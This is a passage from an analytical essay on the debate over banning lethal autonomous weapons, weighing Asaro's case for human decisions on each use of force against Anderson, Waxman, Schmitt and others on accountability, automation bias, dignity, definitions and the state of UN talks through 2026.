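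Heller notes that there is already a gap in accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the vehicle is a family's truck. Heller thinks a gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than this one.

Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it must be accepted. She attributes it partly to criminal law aimed mainly at intended harm and partly to the number of people involved in a strike. For example, an analyst may feel that the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, while the commander relied on that estimate. Software adds more people, including those who label its training data. Bo also cites aviation studies that found pilots remained responsible as control shifted to automated systems. Asaro's human decision-maker could likewise be blamed for a machine's error without having had a real chance to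 catch it.

Holding a state responsible can only partly replace holding a person responsible because, as Human Rights Watch says, states have a duty to prosecute serious violations as well as to provide reparations. But the need for accountability supports only a rule about who answers for an attack. It does not prove Asaro's claim that a human must decide on each killing. A law could make commanders answer for whatever their weapons do after launch, much as the law sometimes holds people liable for harm without proof of fault.

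### The machine as adviser

Asaro answers the claim that machines would save civilians by arguing that if software can tell civilians from fighters better than a soldier can, the army should use it to advise the soldier. He also notes that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that causes mistakes, without automating the decision to fire.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose 900 civilians and 100 fighters pass a guarded position. A soldier working alone mistakes 5 per cent of the civilians for fighters and fails to recognise 20 per cent of the fighters. The machine mistakes 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters and fails to recognise 10 per cent of the fighters. When the machine advises the soldier, the weapon fires only if the machine recommends an attack and the soldier agrees.

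| Who decides (invented figures) | Civilians attacked, out of 900 | Fighters missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 45 | 20 |
| Machine alone | 18 | 10 |
| Machine advises, soldier judges each case independently | about 1 | 28 |
| Machine advises, soldier approves everything | 18 | 10 |

The careful soldier is less accurate than the machine but still makes a large difference, because he catches 95 per cent of its mistakes. That figure assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If both look at the same blurred picture of a man with a spade, they may well make the same mistake. If the soldier repeated half of the machine's errors, nine civilians would come under attack.

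The soldier's care also has a drawback, since the pair miss 28 fighters, who may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Heller calls this kind of problem undertrust, which means rejecting a machine's recommendations without good reason. He concludes that humans should be in the loop only if the weapon can't be trusted. That seems too simple in this example, because even a fairly reliable machine may harm fewer civilians if someone can veto its attacks.

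None of this helps if the soldier approves everything. Automation bias is the tendency to put too much faith in a machine's recommendations, and Heller accepts that a vast amount of research supports its existence. Reports on armies that use such software suggest that soldiers may do little checking. Bo quotes an investigation by the magazine +972 into Lavender, a program that Israel has used to mark people as targets. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, an American targeting program, in which operators could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

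These journalists' reports describe very nearly the arrangement Asaro warned against, in which a human is formally in charge but has no time to think. They are not experiments, and they do not show how many wrong targets the staff approved or how the same people would have done without the software.

If the software's speed lets the army in the example screen 10,000 people where its soldiers could have screened 1,000, and the soldiers approve every target it recommends, then 180 civilians come under attack. That is four times as many as the soldiers would have attacked alone, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. But the army also finds far more fighters. Bo thinks the speed and scale of such advisory systems give them even greater potential for error than autonomous weapons.

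Asaro's advisory system is a good answer when someone has time to check properly, but it does not address the case where the machine does best alone. Suppose the soldier in the example may also fire against the machine's advice, and ignores it completely. He would attack 45 civilians, 27 more than the machine would have. Better training or a stricter rule might prevent that. If neither did, Asaro's principle would still require a human decision, and Asaro does not say how many lives a human decision is worth.

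### Dignity

Campaigners have since relied on arguments about dignity far more than Asaro did in 2012. Human Rights Watch argues that machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life, and that their algorithms would reduce people to data points.

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but advises against basing the case for it on human dignity. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) accepts that these weapons violate dignity in several senses, but points out that other weapons that cause extreme suffering do too, and that philosophers disagree about what dignity is. Dieter Birnbacher, whose work she discusses, argues that living in dread of attack could violate civilians' dignity, but adds that missiles and remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. Sharkey thinks the most convincing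 objection is that machines cannot reliably recognise civilians or understand what people are doing, and she sees no good reason to expect this to change. If it did change, that objection would no longer apply, but the argument from dignity still would.

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, made a sharper criticism of the argument from dignity on the ICRC's law blog in 2018. She argued that if dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own lives, any weapon that kills them, autonomous or not, destroys it. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but then a fatal virus would also violate a patient's dignity. Theomparison with a virus is unfair because nobody sent the virus. A defender of dignity can say that the wrong is in how the people who launch a weapon treat those it may kill.

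Schwarz and Renic defend something like this. They argue that killing has a moral meaning for humans which a machine cannot grasp. They do not claim that soldiers are good, which answers Heller's complaint that his critics romanticise humans. It is less clear why a gunner who shells a map reference must feel that meaning more than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at the same place.

The complaint about data points has a different weakness as an argument for human control. According to Bo, a targeting system can classify somebody as a combatant partly because they regularly change their phone number. If it is wrong to kill people because they fit such a profile, it is still wrong when an officer has spent 20 seconds approving the strike.

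## Whether a ban is premature or unworkable

Someone could accept Asaro's principle and still think a treaty is a poor way to enforce it. Anderson and Waxman expect a ban to fail. They think weapons will become more autonomous anyway, in steps so small that diplomats will never agree where to draw the line, and that the countries most likely to build them will refuse to join or will cheat. They add that much of the technology has civilian uses. Schmitt's practical objection is that it is too soon to ban weapons nobody has built. Most of these claims are predictions, and enough has happened since 2013 to judge many of them.

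### Too early

Schmitt thought prematurity was perhaps the most glaring weakness of Human Rights Watch's proposal. "No such weapons have even left the drawing board," he wrote, so governments that banned them would be guessing at their future form and would give up any that turned out to spare civilians. He was not counting the supervised missile defences already in service, but his claim that no such weapons existed was still doubtful in 2013, because Israel already had the radar-hunting Harpy.

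It is now out of date. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that one had selected and killed anyone on its own. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but that nobody has deployed them widely. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) describes a growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in wars from Ukraine to Lebanon. But people steer most armed drones, so their presence in a war does not show how many chose their own targets.

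Governments can ban a weapon before it is in general use, as the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did in 1995 when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. Anderson and Waxman attribute much of that campaign's success to military officers, who disliked the weapon. If they are right, a ban's timing matters less than whether armies want the weapon, and several powerful armies want autonomy in their weapons.

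Anderson and Waxman do not share Schmitt's objection about timing. They call it shortsighted to put off the legal and ethical debate until the weapons exist, because by then engineers will have settled the design, the government will have spent a great deal of money, and its lawyers will be inclined to find reasons why the result is legal. Asaro also wants to act before a broad range of these weapons appears. He grants that Anderson and Waxman are right about the need for norms, and that the United States is in a unique position to set them because it leads in developing the technology. Asaro, Anderson and Waxman agree that governments should set standards before practice is established, but they disagree about whether to do it by treaty.

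In a 2016 article, Anderson asked why governments were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons, which were still largely hypothetical, but not cyber-weapons, which states were already using. That is a fair question about diplomats' priorities, but it does little to weaken the case for a ban, because someone who wants norms early, as Anderson does, could just as well take cyber-weapons as a warning against waiting too long.

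### Inevitable

Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomous weapons will come. Better sensors and computers will make them possible, and armies will want them because combat is getting faster and governments are under political pressure to protect their own soldiers as well as civilians. American restraint would not stop this, they say, since other countries are developing the same technology.

Asaro replies as a historian of technology that an invention looks inevitable afterwards because it happened, but its success usually depended on other developments. Inventors failed many times to sell the light bulb, and its spread depended on electricity companies and on other appliances, such as toasters, that gave people a reason to want electricity. He also distinguishes three claims that people combine when they call autonomous weapons inevitable: that engineers can build them, that armies will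 adopt them, and that the weapons will be able to obey the law of war. In 2012 he accepted the first claim for simple systems but considered the other two unsettled.

Asaro compared autonomous weapons to the electric car, which had existed for a century, though no one could say its success was inevitable. Electric cars have since taken a large share of the market in China and much of Europe. Their growth still fits his argument, because governments did so much to bring it about through subsidies and emissions rules.

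Anderson and Waxman denied that their prediction was a veiled threat, and wrote in 2013 that the technology was not beyond ethical control and that sensible regulation was both possible and desirable. They thereby concede most of Asaro's general point. If governments can shape the technology, its inevitability is no reason against shaping it by treaty, so Anderson and Waxman need their other arguments to show that a treaty would do this badly.

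One of their more specific forecasts has held up well. They wrote in 2012 that an enemy would jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and that designers might respond by cutting the link and letting the machine operate on its own. In Ukraine, jamming has cut off so many drones from their pilots that both sides have fitted some with software that follows a target during the final approach, after the pilot has chosen it. These drones are still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but letting the software choose the target would be a short step.

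Both sides also get around jamming by controlling drones through a long spool of fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact. Jamming has therefore led to one solution that reduces the human role and another that preserves it, which is roughly what Asaro means by contingency. But cables don't suit every mission, and an army that can't use one still has the incentive Anderson and Waxman described.

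They also predicted in 2013 that real autonomy would probably remain rare for the foreseeable future and arise mainly where speed made it necessary. This has held so far if the activists are right that use has been limited.

### Where to draw the line

Anderson and Waxman illustrate the small steps with an armed robot that scouts for peacekeepers in a town with snipers. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the operator vetoes it. A later one may fire on its own and ask permission only when it expects more than a set amount of harm to civilians. Then someone jams the link between robot and operator, and the designers remove the link. Each change solves a practical problem, and nobody ever decides to replace the soldier. Anderson and Waxman conclude that even governments that favour a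 ban will find agreement on what to prohibit "unattainable".

The legal scholars who oppose a ban argue that it would be harder to define than the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which others cite as precedents. Everyone knows what a chemical weapon is, they say, so the difficult work in that treaty concerns ingredients that also have lawful industrial uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define what it bans while the technology kept changing. Civilian uses add to the difficulty. Nobody proposes to ban care robots, but the software that decides when an old person needs emergency help may not differ greatly from the software that decides when a weapon should fire.

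Asaro calls the argument from small steps an inventive inversion of the slippery slope. People usually conclude from a slippery slope that they should find a principle on which to stop before reaching the bottom. To Asaro, Anderson and Waxman seem to accept the bottom because no single step down looked too bad. His own stopping principle is that a human must decide on each use of force. In the example of the scout, he could stop at the first version, and would at least have to ask hard questions about the veto in the second. He thinks it is straightforward to define the class of weapons clearly enough and leave negotiators to argue over borderline cases, such as armour that fires at incoming rockets.

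The dual-use objection is weak against the kind of treaty Asaro supports, which would prohibit a way of deciding to use force and would not restrict care robots or driverless cars. It is stronger against Human Rights Watch's 2012 proposal, which also covered development, because the same research could contribute to both cars and weapons.

Neither side accurately predicted how hard it would be to define autonomous weapons. The task was not straightforward, since it took diplomats in Geneva twelve years. But on 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. If Anderson and Waxman meant that states could never agree on what an autonomous weapon is, they were wrong.

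They may still be right about what to prohibit. A definition determines which weapons the talks concern, and a treaty could then ban all of them, ban some or only set conditions for their use. Many governments now favour banning some. The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others. Deen reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, likewise asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A partial ban makes it easier in one respect to decide what to prohibit, because negotiators no longer have to exempt missile defences from a total ban. It also departs from Asaro's principle, which makes no exception for a machine that attacks a tank with people inside it.

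### The countries that would have to agree

Anderson and Waxman predicted that limits on autonomous weapons would gain wide but superficial acceptance and have little effect on the countries most likely to build and use them. They expected adversaries of the United States to have fewer scruples than it does. Some of its Asian allies, worried about China, might even want it to adopt the weapons faster.

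The votes at the UN fit this forecast. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it passed a second by 166 to 3. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similar number in favour in another vote. These resolutions called for reports and consultations but did not ban the weapons. Russia voted against them from the start, and the United States supported the first but voted against the one in 2025.

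At the Convention's Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to start negotiating rules. Nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the Convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

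Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker during the talks. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, it still mentioned negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer promised a binding result. Russia reportedly objected to that version. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States finally agreed to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus over the next two years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms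 producers such as the United States and Russia.

On this point Anderson and Waxman have been right so far. Asaro wrote that a ban would probably find broad public and official support. It has found broad support, but not from some of the governments that matter most.

A treaty is still possible. The campaign against landmines met the same obstacle in the same Convention in the 1990s, and its supporters negotiated the Ottawa treaty of 1997 elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China. Other governments later did much the same with cluster munitions. Løvold thinks states that want rules on autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the Convention too. That leaves the question of what a treaty can achieve without the main military powers.

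Asaro answers that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties have changed behaviour without full compliance. He says manufacturers find it harder to make the weapons at a profit, and armies that use them face trouble with other countries. Anderson and Waxman say many people consider the Ottawa landmine treaty quite successful, but they call it an exception. They prefer the example of submarines. After diplomats failed to ban them, a 1930 treaty required submarine crews to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but this proved impracticable in the Second World War. They concede that the ban on poison gas has lasted much better.

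Some evidence for Asaro comes from his opponents' own essay. Anderson and Waxman recommend that the United States declare national standards for autonomous weapons, as it had for landmines and cluster munitions. They acknowledge in a note that in those cases it was responding to an initiative by campaigners and others abroad. The Pentagon published its cluster-munition policy in July 2008, about six weeks after more than a hundred states had adopted the treaty in Dublin. The United States thus adjusted its policy even though it refused to join the treaty. But the Pentagon relaxed the policy in 2017, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

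Recent withdrawals weaken the analogy more. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, the last of them in February 2026. Ukraine, which the treaty does not allow to leave during a war, declared that it was suspending its obligations. All five countries that left the landmine treaty border Russia, which never joined it.

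The governments that left the landmine ban had kept to it while they felt safe and dropped it when a neighbour outside the treaty frightened them, which is very close to what Anderson and Waxman feared. Most members have stayed, so Asaro's claim that such treaties affect behaviour still holds. But the pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons would probably be greater, since a landmine is an old and fairly simple device, whereas an army without autonomous drones might have its drones jammed while its enemy's keep flying.

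Cheating would also be easier to hide than with mines, which inspectors can dig up. A weapon that can work with or without an operator's approval may need only a change in a software setting to switch between the two, as with the South Korean sentry guns. Asaro seems too optimistic when he says that a ban on autonomous weapons should be no harder to implement than other arms treaties. Anderson and Waxman's forecast that members of a treaty would defect from it remains untested, because no such treaty exists.

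### National standards instead

As an alternative to a ban, Anderson and Waxman propose that the US government first develop principles for designing, testing and using the weapons, and apply them from the research stage. It would then explain those principles in public, share test results with allies, and eventually base common export controls on the principles. In the 2013 paper, their model for the international part is the group of experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Anderson and Waxman do not rule out a treaty that regulates the weapons by type of operation, but they warn that rules drafted in a hurry would soon be obsolete.

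The plan depends on armed forces being open about their weapons, and Anderson and Waxman admit that defence ministries are strongly inclined to keep them secret. It is also hard to discuss publicly whether a weapon meets a legal standard when the answer depends on secret code.

The United States has followed part of their advice. The Pentagon issued its directive a few months after their first essay and reissued it in January 2023, and neither version requires a person to approve each attack. That same year, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries later endorsed, though Russia and China did not.

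If a treaty is unworkable because the most dangerous governments will not sign it, a voluntary declaration is hardly more workable when they decline to sign that too. Anderson and Waxman can still argue that a declaration restricts its supporters less, since they remain free to build weapons that pass the legal tests, while a ban would disarm those who obeyed it.

Both sides also claim their approach would guide research. Asaro expects a ban to shift money towards tools that help people make better decisions. Anderson and Waxman think engineers who know the legal tests in advance will design weapons to pass them. Asaro's prediction cannot be checked because no ban exists. The directive alone is not enough to confirm Anderson and Waxman's, because nobody knows what the Pentagon would have built without it.

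Governments can adopt national standards faster than a treaty and revise them as the technology changes, but they can also abandon them faster. A new administration can rewrite the Pentagon's directive without consulting another government, whereas the countries that left the landmine treaty had to give notice, explain their reasons and wait six months.
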